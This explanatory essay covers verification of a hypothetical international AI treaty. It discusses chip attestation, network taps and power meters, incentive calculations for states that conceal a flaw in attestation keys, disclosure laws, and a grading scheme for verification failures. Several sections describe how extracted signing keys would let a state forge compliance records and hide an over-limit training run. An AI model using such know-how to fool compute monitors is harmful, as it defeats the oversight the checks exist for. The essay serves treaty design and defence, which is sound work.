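# What an AI Treaty Should Do When One of Its Verification Layers Is Found Broken

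## How an AI agreement would be verified, and what it means for a layer to break

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would be a treaty, or something close to one, in which states accept limits on how they train or use the most powerful AI systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several, with rules such as a cap on the computing used to train one model, or a safety test that a model must pass before wide release. Verification means checking that the other side keeps these rules. It would draw on several kinds of evidence at once, and any one kind can fail. For example, someone may find a flaw in a chip, sensor or method that both sides relied on, even though nobody has shown that anyone cheated. How the parties should respond depends on what the checks were and exactly what the flaw prevents them from verifying.

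States would want to check that their rivals were complying with an AI agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would benefit both sides but is often out of reach. They cite a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals negotiators could consider, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 followed.

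Most proposals start from computing hardware because it is harder to copy and hide than algorithms and training data, which are files. The specialised chips that train large models come from very few factories and draw a great deal of power. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals, four of which set a firm ceiling on a single run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

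### The six layers

Baker and colleagues call the state being checked the prover and the state checking it the verifier. The verifier must establish four things: that the prover's declared chips did the work the prover declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the same chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large stock of undeclared chips exists. A *verification layer* is a set of checks that share the same means and assumptions and could give evidence of compliance without the other layers. Baker and colleagues identify six such layers.

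The on-chip layer uses security features inside AI chips to keep signed logs of what the chips run. It gives a closer view of the computation than any other layer, but the evidence comes from the same chip that runs the computation, and the verifier may have no reason to trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it.

Network taps sit outside the chips and copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier compares the sample with the traffic the declared work should produce. Engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest ones require new hardware close to the chips. A tap is also of little use on encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the key. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way to check traffic without the prover handing over secrets. The prover keeps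 the traffic, and the verifier receives only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of it. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a sealed auditing system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method that also requires no processor trusted by both sides.

Analog sensors measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and the verifier uses these readings to estimate a site's total computing. The verifier then re-runs random pieces of the declared work on a separate, secure cluster to confirm that the work was real, and checks whether the declared jobs account for the whole estimate. The method is imprecise, and Baker and colleagues think it best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

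The other three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet verifiers regularly in person. Interviews might expose a violation through inconsistent answers. National intelligence agencies can work without the prover's cooperation, but third countries cannot easily check what the agencies report. Frontier models have so far involved many people. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and the Gemini paper lists 1,254. A government that confined the forbidden work to a small, vetted and closely watched group would have less to fear from all three layers, and the number of possible witnesses falls as AI takes over more of the engineering.

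On-site inspection supports several layers in this scheme and is not a separate layer. For example, inspectors can confirm that chips are where the prover says they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

Several layers provide redundancy because a cheater has to get past all of them. The checks within one layer provide much less redundancy, since they share assumptions and one false assumption can defeat them all at once.

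### Signing keys and attestation

The on-chip layer relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme uses two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A secure scheme also makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

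*Attestation* applies this to a chip. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about what it is and what it is running. The manufacturer fuses the key into the chip at the factory, as Nvidia does with its H100 processor, and a certificate confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. When the chip starts, secure boot allows only approved system software to load. The chip then signs a hash of what it has loaded, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate. For a treaty, Baker and colleagues would extend this to *workload certificates*, signed records that link a finished model to the code and data that produced it.

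The definition of an attestation report in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) requires that nobody can extract the signing key from the device. A signature proves only that someone who had the key made it. Anyone who holds a copy of the key outside the chip can therefore sign false records that pass every check. For example, Scher and Thiergart write that an extracted key could make a chip appear to be in one place while it runs in another.

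*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are deployable now, and commercial attestation is near-term, the second step. Attestation that could withstand a hostile government with the chip in its own laboratory still needs research and development, as do on-chip counters of operations and cryptographic proofs of training. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Harack and colleagues likewise judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

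Part of the gap exists because chipmakers designed the existing features to protect cloud customers who share a machine. As Ansari notes, these features do not protect the processor against physical attack. Under a treaty, the suspect is the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. The features have also had many vulnerabilities. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind, and the TEE.fail attack of 2025 extracted attestation keys from commercial server processors. Parties to an agreement that relies on attestation should expect it to be broken at some point.

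### Correctness, completeness and continuity of knowledge

Attested records are one input to a larger check of each party's *baseline declaration*, its statement of everything it holds that the agreement covers. Nuclear inspectors test a declaration for *correctness*, meaning that what the state declared is true, and *completeness*, meaning that it declared everything it should have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, used to focus on declared sites. After the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, it began a programme in 1993 to verify completeness as well, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

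Chip attestation mostly helps verify correctness, since undeclared chips send no records. Completeness is harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten take the world's stock of frontier AI chips to be 20.2 million and estimate that about a million have no traceable owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but are much less reliable below that. An attestation failure can also undermine completeness if forged location records can conceal that declared chips have left their site, because those chips then become hidden.

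*Continuity of knowledge* is an unbroken record, from seals, cameras or other monitoring, that verified items have not moved or changed since the last check. It saves inspectors a great deal of work, because they do not have to measure the contents again if a seal is intact. But they cannot repair a gap in the record afterwards. A camera that comes back on shows only what is in the room now, so inspectors may have to rebuild the record from a fresh count. The IAEA faced this problem in Iran. For AI chips, a steady stream of attested records would serve the same purpose as a seal.

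### What it means for a layer to break

A layer is broken when its evidence can no longer support a finding of compliance. The seriousness of the break depends on how many devices it affects, how far back in time it reaches, and whether anyone exploited it.

A *systemic flaw* is a defect in a design, key or method that affects every device of a type, on both sides if both use that type. A power meter that drifts out of calibration, by contrast, only needs maintenance. Even if an attacker would have to work on each chip separately, a systemic flaw forces the verifier to doubt all of them. Ansari points out that altering or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state, so the number of compromised chips might be small, but the verifier cannot tell which ones they are. Repair is also slow. A software update can fix some firmware flaws, but flaws in the silicon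 usually last as long as the chip does.

Some failures affect only future evidence. If a contractor cuts the cable to a network tap, the verifier stops receiving traffic but keeps what it has already collected. An extractable signing key is worse because it also casts doubt on past records, in two ways. First, a forger can sign a new record and backdate it. The verifier can guard against this by storing a dated copy, or just a hash, of each record as it arrives. Second, somebody may have found the flaw long before it became public and been sending false records all along. Dated copies don't protect against this, because the records were already false when they arrived. *Retroactive invalidation* is the discovery that evidence already accepted could have been forged or wrong, so that past findings lose support, though they may still be true.

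A weakness can exist without anyone having used it. A *no-fault failure* is the loss of a layer without a proven violation by any party, and from outside it can look just like careful cheating. The IAEA lists tampering with seals and surveillance among the known methods of concealment, so a loss of monitoring is sometimes itself a sign of concealment. As Cankaya describes, the checks deter less if a cheat can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate breach. Ansari's preferred standard, hardware on which tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later, would reduce this doubt, but it does nothing against a method of extraction that leaves no marks.

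### A running example

The following case and its figures are fictional. Two states, A and B, have agreed that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations. The agreement has been in force for 18 months, and both states are in the same position.

| | Each party |
|---|---|
| Declared AI chips | 1,000,000 |
| Declared data centres | 100 |
| Attested records | from every chip |
| Power meters | at all 100 sites |
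| Network taps | at 20 sites |
| Interviews | with staff |
| Inspectors | 60, in teams of five |
| Time a team needs per site | one week |

Together A and B declare about a tenth of the world stock that Koopmanschap and Barten report. An average site holds 10,000 chips. Each party can field 12 teams, so visiting all of the other side's sites once takes a little over eight weeks.

A violation would need little of this capacity. Suppose that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly the rate of an H100-class chip. A run at the ceiling of 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29 days on 100,000 chips and 290 days at one average site. In 18 months, a party's million chips could do nearly 190 times as much computation. The run would therefore use only about half of one percent of the party's capacity over that period, which is a small share to detect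 with a power meter.

A researcher now shows that an attacker can extract the attestation keys from the chips. The flaw affects every chip in the fleet, so any record that either party has sent since the agreement began could be a forgery, though nobody has evidence that any of them is.

The other layers still work, but they were never meant to verify the agreement on their own. The meters show how much electricity each site used, but a permitted job and a forbidden one can draw the same power, and the verifier had relied on the attested records to know which jobs ran. Taps cover 20 sites. At the other 80, which hold about 800,000 of each party's chips if the sites are of equal size, the agreement's routine monitoring now provides only meter readings and staff interviews.

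## Reporting the flaw: who must tell whom, and why a state might stay silent

In the running example, a researcher makes the flaw public. Suppose instead that a government laboratory in state A works out how to extract the attestation keys, and nobody else knows. A and state B go on accepting each other's records. The parties cannot begin to repair the layer until somebody tells B, so the agreement has to make telling B the better choice for A.

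### What A could do with the flaw

A could report it at once. Both sides would then lose the on-chip layer, A would probably have to admit more inspectors, and B would ask how long A had known.

State A could exploit the flaw by forging records that show permitted work while some of its chips train a model above the agreed ceiling. If A did this only once, the power meters would probably not reveal it.

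A could also keep to the training limit but use the flaw to spy on B. Anyone with an extracted key can make an ordinary machine pass for a genuine secure chip, and B's software might then send it data or model weights that B meant only for protected hardware. A's intelligence agencies would want to keep this access, which they would lose if A reported the flaw.

Finally, A might stay silent even if it has complied all along. Its evidence of compliance is 18 months of records, and reporting the flaw would cast doubt on them. B might also suspect that A knew about the flaw because A had used it. A nervous official could decide to say nothing and hope that A replaces the chips before anyone notices.

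### How soon somebody else would find it

A secret flaw is more useful to its holder the longer it stays secret. Two 2017 studies estimated how often a second person finds a software flaw that somebody already knows about. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 flaws whose holders had kept them private, and estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws and estimated a yearly rate of 15% to 20%. The monthly rates are roughly 0.5% for the first estimate and 1.4% to 1.9% for the second. The first is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet.

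Both estimates date from a time when people did nearly all of the searching. AI models now do much of it, and they find flaws that people had missed for decades. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a flaw in the programming language PHP that the security firm Calif found by pairing AI models with human experts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects many more, and in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* it told organisations to get ready for a wave of fixes to old software.

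These cases are not enough to calculate a new monthly rate, but some forecasts give a rough idea of its size. In 2026 American AI labs found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and withheld the details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, guessed that Chinese models would make the same discoveries in about 12 months, and quoted another commentator who expected six to nine. An average wait of 12 months means a chance of about 8% in any one month. A source in a Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones overall.

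Chips may not follow the same pattern. AI speeds up the study of code and mathematics, but some attacks on chips need probes, a laboratory and weeks of hands-on work. Others would probably rediscover a flaw in a chip's firmware much sooner than one that an attacker can reach only by opening the chip's package.

### A worked decision

Simple expected values show how these rates affect A's choice. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

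Let *g* be what A gains from each month of secrecy, and *h* the chance in each month that the flaw comes to light because B or an outside researcher finds it and announces it. A will replace its chips in 24 months, and after that the flaw is worth nothing to anyone. The expected number of months of secrecy is

M = (1 − (1 − h)^24) / h

and the chance that the flaw comes to light within the 24 months is h × M.

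If it does, A loses 10 points. Four of these come from losing the layer, and the other six from the suspicion that falls on A's past records. With probability *q*, B can also prove that A knew and hid it, and A then pays a penalty *P*. The expected value of staying silent is therefore

g × M − h × M × (10 + q × P)

If A reports the flaw, it loses the same 10 points, for certain and at once. A *safe harbour* rule would reduce this loss by barring B from treating a prompt report, or the doubt it casts on old records, as evidence that the reporting party cheated. Suppose the rule removes the six points A would lose to suspicion, so that A loses only four by reporting.

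With a gain of one point a month and an even chance that B can prove concealment, the results are as follows.

| Chance per month that the flaw comes to light | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, no penalty for concealment | 21.5 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Silence, penalty of 120 | 14.7 | −7.7 | −55.2 |
| Report, no safe harbour | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Report, with safe harbour | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Without a penalty for concealment, A does better by staying silent at every rate, even with a safe harbour. At 2% a month, close to the higher of the old estimates, a penalty alone is not enough, because A loses 7.7 points by staying silent and 10 by reporting. A then reports only if the agreement also has a safe harbour. At 10%, the penalty is enough by itself. Faster AI bug-finding therefore helps the agreement here, as long as concealment carries a penalty.

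At a 0.5% rate neither rule works, and the penalty would have to rise to about 450 before A preferred to report under the safe harbour. A state that wanted to use the flaw for forbidden training would also be harder to deter. If its gain were five points a month, the penalty would have to be about 500 even at the 2% rate. No reporting clause is likely to persuade a government that has already decided to cheat, so the other verification layers would have to detect the cheating.

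The safe harbour matters most to the state that has nothing to gain. If *g* is zero and *h* is 0.5%, this state loses an average of 7.9 points by staying silent, even with the penalty in place, but would lose 10 by reporting. The safe harbour reduces the loss from reporting to 4, so the state reports. Changing this state's decision is probably the most useful thing a reporting clause can do, because an honest but nervous party is the one most likely to respond to it.

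An even chance of proof is a high estimate, since B would need a document, a defector or an intercepted message to show what A knew and when. Doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the whistleblower programme and the staff interviews also support the reporting duty by raising *q*. The calculation leaves out the risk that B may have found the same flaw and kept quiet about it, in which case A's silence leaves its own secrets exposed. It also treats A as a single decision-maker. In practice, the intelligence agency benefits from the access while the foreign ministry answers for the concealment, so A's choice depends heavily on which of them decides.

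### What national rules already require

In the United States, an interagency group decides whether the government will disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The charter for this process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. If the group withholds a flaw, officials must review that decision after a year, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Agencies can also ask the National Security Council for an exception to the process, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*.

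The White House defended keeping some flaws secret as a way to act against highly capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected. A flaw in a rival's AI chips would serve that purpose well. A yearly review is also slow. If the flaw has a 10% chance of coming to light each month, there is a 72% chance that it does so before the first review.

China's government learns of flaws early by a different route. Under rules in force since September 2021, vendors must report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) reports that the rules also forbid giving the information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore tell an American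 chipmaker about an attestation flaw in its chips, but not a joint commission with foreign members. China would need to write an exemption before it could comply with a treaty duty to report. According to B2B Cyber Security, analysts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suspect that the ministry's database supplies state hackers with new flaws. A rival state would then have reason to doubt that a report stayed with the ministry's engineers.

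The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets the shortest deadlines of the three. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and in the running example nobody has evidence of a single forged record, so the chipmaker would have no duty to report under this part of the act. A treaty would need a lower threshold for reporting, because the parties can no longer rely on the evidence once forgery is possible.

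None of these systems is built to give a foreign rival early notice, which an AI agreement would need. Even an ordinary report to the manufacturer would favour one side, because the government of the country where the chipmaker is based would probably hear about the flaw first.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

Secrecy can also serve an honest purpose by giving engineers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of a flaw. That time can be short. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and reported two critical flaws to its maintainers. Word leaked in October 2026, one day before the planned announcement (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*), and the maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

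The secret had probably got out before that. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), the first attempts to attack PHP servers dated from 17 October, four days before the fixes. Somebody had either passed the details on in private or found the flaws independently. Large-scale attempts began soon after the fixes came out. This is common, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Still, the damage seems to have been limited. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

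PHP's maintainers could offer users a patch. A flaw in the silicon of two million chips may be fixable only by replacing the chips, which would take several years, and the flaw would not stay secret that long. A secrecy period under an AI agreement could therefore give the parties time to put other checks in place, but not to finish the repair.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The second case is closer to the problem a treaty faces, because a government and a few companies had to decide whom to tell about a weakness that affected everyone. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named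 no algorithm, withheld their methods, and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

Word of the discovery spread slowly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the government had been discussing it privately since the summer. By this account, the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing. Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Some large companies also received briefings. The public heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, urged a faster move to newer encryption.

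This could easily have been a verification flaw. Nvidia's H100 signs its attestation reports with an elliptic-curve key. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or the older RSA method was affected. If the United States had been party to an AI agreement that relied on such signatures, it might have known for months that they were in doubt while its treaty partner kept accepting them.

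The government also tried to control the research itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to the sources in the Reuters story carried by Geo News. The agency was considering a right to see significant findings first and a requirement that researchers hold American security clearances. One of the sources warned that some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own work. If the NSA had the right to see findings first, a flaw in attestation keys would be reported to the agency with the most to gain from keeping it secret.

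The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, objected to part of this approach in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supported careful disclosure, with time for defenders to prepare, but argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Mowshowitz thinks that the government should make this decision and that a pause could gain between a few months and a year or two. During a pause, however, defenders would not learn what is about to break.

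Goldwasser's distinction seems right for verification technology: a state could reasonably keep a method of attack secret for a while, but it has a much weaker case for discouraging people from looking for weaknesses. Each party wants to know about a weakness before the other side has used it for long, and a pause on such research that binds only one country's labs leaves the search to everyone else.

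### What the reporting clause has to settle

The clause should first define when the duty to report begins. If it begins only once a laboratory has extracted a key, a state can avoid it by leaving the experiment unfinished. The AI labs in the cryptography case were in this position, since they believed an attack was within reach but had not carried one out. A better trigger would be credible evidence that an attack is feasible, whether the government, its contractors or the chipmaker holds it. The European stages would suit this trigger well, with a brief warning within 24 hours, a technical account within 72, and a full report once the facts are clear. The warning could be tentative, and the parties would need a separate way to deal with false reports.

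The report should go to both governments and to the *joint technical commission*, the standing body of the parties' experts, at the same time. The manufacturer needs it too, but the report should not go only through the manufacturer. A state that fears giving away a method of attack could deposit a hash of its full findings on the first day and hand over the findings later. The hash would establish the date of the findings, which the state would need to claim the safe harbour.

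The safe harbour has to be narrow. It should protect a party for finding the flaw, but not for using it. Otherwise a state could forge records for six months and then gain immunity by reporting its "discovery". The protection should also expire at the reporting deadline, since a state that could claim it at any time would have no reason to report promptly.

How long the parties may keep the flaw from the public depends on what they can do in the meantime. A few weeks might be enough to move inspectors, secure the stored records and prepare to withdraw trust from the affected keys. The PHP case suggests that the secrecy should end automatically if the details leak or if anyone sees the flaw in use. The parties should never keep the flaw secret from each other.

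Outside researchers need protection from both governments. A researcher who reports a flaw to the commission could break China's rules on foreign disclosure, and the United States could classify the finding under the NSA's proposals. The parties could each promise not to prosecute anyone for reporting to the commission in confidence, and not to classify the report in a way that keeps it from the other side. A reward would also help, because the researcher could otherwise sell the flaw to an intelligence agency. Outside discovery also raises *h*, so each additional person who is free to look for flaws makes concealment less worthwhile for a state.

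Other states may rely on the same chips and have no fix ready. Events in December 2026 illustrate the risk of telling such users too little. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA described a "significant threat" on the same day that it joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Nobody named the affected algorithms. The price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by more than a quarter within days, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

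A treaty notice could be more useful without being more dangerous if it named the affected device types, the date from which their records are in doubt, and the checks to use in the meantime, and left out how the attack works. Naming the devices would give attackers a hint about where to look, but a party that does not know which records are in doubt will go on relying on all of them.

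## Confirming the failure and grading how serious it is

When one party reports a flaw, both know that something may be wrong but not how serious it is. Extra inspections and limits on activity are expensive, so before imposing them in full, the parties should establish whether the flaw is real, which devices and dates it affects, which findings of compliance it undermines, and whether another verification layer depends on the same part.

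### Establishing the facts

A single experiment can confirm that a chip's signing key is extractable. Each party picks chips at random from the other's declared fleet, and the laboratory that reported the flaw tries to extract their keys. The parties' experts then switch the chips off and lock them under joint seal. They write a random message and ask the laboratory to sign it as one of the sealed chips. If the signature passes the normal check against that chip's certificate, the laboratory must have the key. Random selection matters because a government with influence over a chip factory could copy a few keys during manufacture and later present them as extracted.

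A failed attempt to demonstrate a flaw proves much less than a successful one, since a better-equipped laboratory might succeed. Some flaws cannot be cleanly demonstrated, as in the cryptography case of December 2026. The experts would then have to judge how feasible the attack was and issue a provisional finding.

The same experiment shows how widespread the flaw is. If the laboratory extracts keys from all of 30 randomly chosen chips of one type, the parties can be 95% confident that at least 90% of that type is vulnerable. They need a separate sample for each chip model and firmware version, because a flaw in one may be absent from another.

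The period in doubt begins when the first vulnerable device entered service, not when someone found the flaw. If a firmware update had introduced the flaw five months ago, the first 13 months of records in the running example would not be in doubt. Under the IAEA's rule for its own equipment, if a security-critical component is compromised, inspectors cannot authenticate the data or use it to draw conclusions. The rule applies whether or not anyone has exploited the weakness, and an AI agreement could adopt it for all new records from affected chips.

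Next, the experts should check what other evidence remains for each claim the layer supported. In the running example, the claim that no training run exceeded the ceiling has lost most of its support. The claim that neither party has a stock of undeclared chips has lost less, because it never depended mainly on attestation.

Verification layers can share parts that are easy to overlook. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, network taps and analog sensors are separate layers, but both rely on small trusted computing clusters to analyse data or re-run declared work, so a flaw in those clusters would weaken both. If the clusters use the same AI chips as the data centres, a leaked attestation key would compromise any cluster that the verifier trusts only because of its attestation, though joint guards would still protect a cluster. A break in a widely used signature algorithm could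 also affect taps and meters that sign their readings. Each party could file a list of such dependencies when the agreement begins, because tracing them during a crisis would take time.

### What START did about broken detectors

The best treaty precedent involves a much simpler instrument, the neutron detector. Under START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, inspectors used neutron detectors to check that objects declared non-nuclear really were. The treaty's standing Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission first agreed rules for using the detectors at weapons storage areas, in *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment at Weapons Storage Areas*. In September 1995, it extended them to other inspections with Agreement 34, *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, which became Annex 15 to the treaty's inspection protocol.

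The inspecting party owned the detectors but stored them in the host country, so each side had reason to worry about what the other might do to them. The host received a sample of each model and had 30 days to approve or refuse it. The host then had five days to examine each set delivered, and could partly take it apart. The inspecting party kept up to three sets at each point of entry, in its own tamper-proof containers. An arriving inspection team had up to four hours to choose a set and test it.

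The test began with two readings of background radiation. If they differed by no more than 30% of their average, the team used that average. Otherwise it took a third reading and compared it with the closer of the first two, and rejected the detector if these also differed by more than 30%. The team then placed a small neutron source against the detector and took two more readings, which also had to agree within 30%. From these readings it calculated the detector's sensitivity:

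sensitivity = (average reading with source − average background) / (counting time × source strength)

The measured sensitivity had to be within 15% of the value that a laboratory had measured and marked on the detector, with the difference calculated as a percentage of the two values' average. Suppose the background readings are 90 and 110 counts, and the readings with the source are 20,000 and 21,000. Subtracting the average background from the average source reading leaves 20,400 counts. Dividing that by a counting time of 150 seconds and a source strength of 6.8 gives a sensitivity of 20. A detector marked 22 would pass, with a difference of 9.5%, but one marked 24 would fail, with a difference of 18%.

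If at least one set worked and its container was intact, the team used it. If all the containers showed tampering, the team could use a spare set it had brought, after the host's ordinary equipment check and the same test. If the containers were intact but none of the sets worked, the host could examine the spare more thoroughly before the team used it. This could delay naming the inspection site by up to 12 hours, but never beyond the treaty's normal deadline.

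The inspecting party had to take the broken sets home and tell the host what had caused the malfunction and what it was doing to prevent another. The annex imposed no such duty in cases of tampering, presumably because the sets had been on the host's territory. If no detector worked at the inspection site itself, the team recorded this and continued the inspection without one.

Either side could declare the stored sets inoperable, and the rule could afford to be this generous because a false claim gained so little.

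### Why these rules do not cover a flaw in every device

Annex 15 depends on spares. If each detector has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others, the chance that three stored sets and the spare all fail is about 1 in 160,000. But if the 5% is the chance of a design flaw in the detector model, all four fail together 5% of the time. Similarly, a spare AI chip of the same type has the same extractable key as the chip it replaces.

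The test would also miss a leaked key. It compares a detector with a known source, which reveals drift and damage. A chip whose key has leaked still produces valid signatures, so it would pass any test of whether it works. The parties need to test whether anyone else can produce the same signatures, as the sealed-chip experiment does.

Annex 15 also has no rule for readings that inspectors took before they found the fault. Twelve hours is long enough to examine a spare set, but far too short to replace all the detectors. The treaty listed approved equipment by manufacturer and model, so replacing the detectors took a new agreement, which is reproduced in the US Mission in Geneva's *Document Signed on Replacement of Radiation Detection Equipment* (2005). An AI agreement would need to provide the authority to approve a substitute before its main instrument failed.

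Nuclear safety rules deal with shared causes more directly. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, explained in a 1980 letter that operators must act when a safety system loses its required redundancy. At some plants, if an emergency diesel generator fails, operators have 24 hours to establish that the cause does not affect the others or to test them. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to any unexplained attestation fault, so that a technician who finds one bad chip cannot just replace it without checking whether others are affected.

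### Responses written for a suspected party

Baker and colleagues list five responses, from least to most severe, for a verifier with inconclusive evidence about the other side's compliance, such as a suggestive interview or an odd test result. In a no-fault failure, the doubt is about the instrument and affects both parties, so some of these responses fit better than others.

Requests for clarification are well suited to confirming a failure. The first questions would go to the chipmaker and the laboratory that found the flaw, and both parties to the treaty should see the answers.

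A focused investigation applies the usual methods more intensively to a suspicious site, organisation or group of employees. Baker and colleagues add that its cost gives the party under investigation a reason to be careful. But when every chip has the same flaw, no site is more suspicious than another, and the owner could not have prevented the problem by being careful. The parties should then choose extra checks at random across both fleets, unless other evidence points to a particular place.

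More intrusive checks could replace some of the missing information. A compliance test that normally gives only a yes or no answer could give more detail, and more people could see the declarations. At the extreme, the verifier could read the other side's code. These checks would expose the secrets of parties that may have done nothing wrong, so they should apply equally to both sides and end on a fixed date.

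Precautionary pauses, in which a party switches off some or all of its computing clusters, are a suitable response to a serious instrument failure if both parties pause. They stop violations on declared chips while the experts work, but they have a high economic cost.

Partial penalties are unsuited to a no-fault failure, because they would punish a party for a flaw in its chips and give it a reason to conceal the next one. Baker and colleagues suggest them for a different problem, deterring a party from hiding one large violation among many ambiguous ones. The parties should reserve penalties for conduct during the failure, such as refusing to hand over chips for testing.

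A similar problem arises with presuming that a state is cheating if it provides no evidence. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are proposed security features for AI chips that would let states check how other states use the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states that fail to provide verification can expect retaliation, probably including an end to the others' own compliance. That threat makes sense if a state could provide evidence and refuses. But if a flaw has made the evidence worthless, the threat could end the agreement even though no state has violated it. Confirming a flaw should therefore suspend the presumption for the affected records but leave it in force for every check a party can still carry out.

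### A four-level grading

The nuclear industry already grades failures that have harmed nobody. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* explains that the scale covers weakened safety provisions as well as releases of radiation. Nuclear Engineering International lists a 2006 event at the Forsmark plant in Sweden as Level 2 on the seven-level scale because a common cause had degraded several safety functions. Officials can also give a provisional rating and revise it later, and an AI agreement should allow the same. But the country where the event occurs assigns the rating, which would not work between rivals who both own the faulty chips.

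An AI agreement could use the following grades, which depend on how much evidence the parties still have, not on whether anyone cheated.

| Grade | What the experts find | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated fault | Some devices have failed, and the cause does not affect others | Replace them and explain the cause; inspections continue |
| 2. Weakened layer | There is a systemic flaw, but other layers still support every claim | Stop relying on the affected records; check more samples in other layers |
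| 3. Lost layer | There is a systemic flaw, and at least one main claim has too little support left | Grade 2 measures, plus surge inspection and a standstill on listed activities |
| 4. Linked failure | The same flaw also disables a second layer | Grade 3 measures, plus a wider pause and immediate talks between governments |

Each grade should come with a list of devices and a range of dates. If the range includes records the parties have already accepted, a review of past findings also begins, whatever the grade.

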